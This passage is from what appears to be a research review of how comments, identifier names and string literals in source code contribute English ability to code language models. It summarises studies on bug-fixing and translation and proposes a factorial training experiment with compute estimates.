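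These results don't show that a model can do without English names, because the models saw the real names in the pairs and in ordinary code, and about 105 billion of their training tokens were general text such as books and news articles. Paul and colleagues also report no general English tests. Using their placeholders may be a better way to run the experiment with random names. Each placeholder is a single token, so hiding a name doesn't make the file longer or fill it with unpredictable characters.

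The method was also tried on models that had already finished training. The largest model still scored 10.7% on BigCodeBench after training on an extra 8 billion tokens of paired code. The smaller amount of paired code may be the reason. Even so, the result suggests that editing the code used in later training may not show how the same edit would affect a model trained from scratch.

*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned existing models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on edited code. Its tests included general English questions on physical commonsense, school science and logic. The researchers removed comments, moved them to the wrong place, replaced them with nonsense, or gave variables neutral names. As a group, these edits lowered scores less than changes to the structure of the code, such as removing all spaces or turning a program into a flowchart, especially on maths and programming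 tests. Models trained on code with misleading comments or made-up keywords often did about as well as models trained on code with milder edits.

These results don't show that comments and names contribute little English. The models could already read English before fine-tuning, and every example kept its English instruction. The original comments were often sparse, so there was little to remove. The comparison between the two groups is also confounded, because one of the structural changes replaced every name when it translated programs into an imaginary language.

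### Do comments teach, or only inform?

A comment can help a model that learns from it during training or reads it later. Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, tested both by fine-tuning existing code models on faulty Java functions with and without comments. The table shows how often the models produced exactly the right correction.

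| Comments present | CodeT5+ (220M) | DeepSeek-Coder (1.3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither in fine-tuning nor in the test | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| In fine-tuning only | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| In the test only | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| In both | 9.8% | 12.8% |

Fine-tuning on comments didn't help the two models fix code without comments. It helped a lot when the test functions had comments too, so the models had apparently learned to use comments rather than learned more about programming from them. Both models had trained on code with comments before the study, so a model that had never seen comments might respond differently.

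The gains are also probably larger than real comments would bring. GPT-3.5 wrote the comments from the corrected functions, so some of them may have revealed the correction. Comments about how a function worked influenced the models most, and those seem the most likely to have revealed it.

Poor comments can make code translation less accurate. *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation* (Gupta, Meena and colleagues, 2026) tested only existing models, including StarCoder. StarCoder correctly translated 152 of 200 C programs to C++ when they had no comments, 161 when GPT-4o-mini had added comments, and 113 when the smaller model Mistral 7B had added them. The English in comments clearly affects how StarCoder handles code, but these results don't show where it learned to read that English.

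### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would use only source files, as SantaCoder's developers did, so that no Markdown file or issue thread could supply the English. Researchers would train one model on each of eight versions of the files, covering every combination of keeping or removing identifier names, string literals, and comments (including docstrings). To separate the effects of docstrings from those of other comments, they could train two more models, one on files with only the docstrings removed and one on files with only the other comments removed.

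All eight combinations are needed because one source of English may make up for the loss of another. Suppose a model scores 40% on a reading test when its training files have both comments and meaningful names, 38% when they have only one of the two, and 25% when they have neither. Removing only the comments would lower the score by 2 points, but removing them from files that already lack meaningful names would lower it by 13.

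Single-token placeholders could replace the names and strings, numbered randomly in each file so that `VAR_7` has no consistent meaning across files. Every version of the code, including the complete one, should be reformatted the same way. Since removing comments shortens the files, the researchers should train two comment-free models, one on the same files as the model trained with comments and another on the same number of tokens.

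A few more versions would show why a source of English helps:

| Version of the data | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Names from an unrelated file, used consistently | Whether the words have to fit what the code does |
| Comments moved to unrelated files | Whether comments have to describe the code beside them |
| Comments without any code | Whether the code adds anything to the English |
| Ordinary prose in place of the comments | Whether comments teach less English than general text |

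The models have to be large enough for the complete version to score above chance, because otherwise there is no ability to remove. Aryabumi and colleagues' code-only model, with 470 million parameters and 200 billion training tokens, scored above chance on average across their English reasoning tests. A model with 1 billion parameters would allow some margin, but SantaCoder is about that size and its reported scores were at chance. The researchers should therefore train and test the complete version before paying to train the rest.

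Each run would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, with 10⁹ parameters and 2 × 10¹¹ tokens. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish one run in about 35 days. With three runs for each of the eight main versions, 64 such chips would finish all 24 runs in about two weeks. Each source of English would be present in 12 runs and absent from 12. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of a source's average effect would be about 0.4 points, small enough to detect an effect of about 1 point.

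The tests should compare the probabilities a model assigns to the allowed answers. They should cover grammar (such as whether "the nights are cold" gets a higher probability than "the nights is cold"), puzzles like those in bAbI, reading comprehension, and the four commonsense tests. Social IQa is especially relevant because Kumar and Garrabrant's concern is about knowledge of people. The researchers should also repeat the tests after giving every model the same small amount of English text, since a model trained on placeholders may have learned useful structure but no vocabulary.

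A test of where world knowledge comes from has to be built from the training files. Researchers could search the files for facts, such as the capital of Kenya, and sort them by whether they appear only in comments, only in identifiers or only in string literals. If a model trained without the string literals could no longer reproduce the facts that appear only there but could still reproduce the others, this would show that the original model had learned the missing facts from literals.
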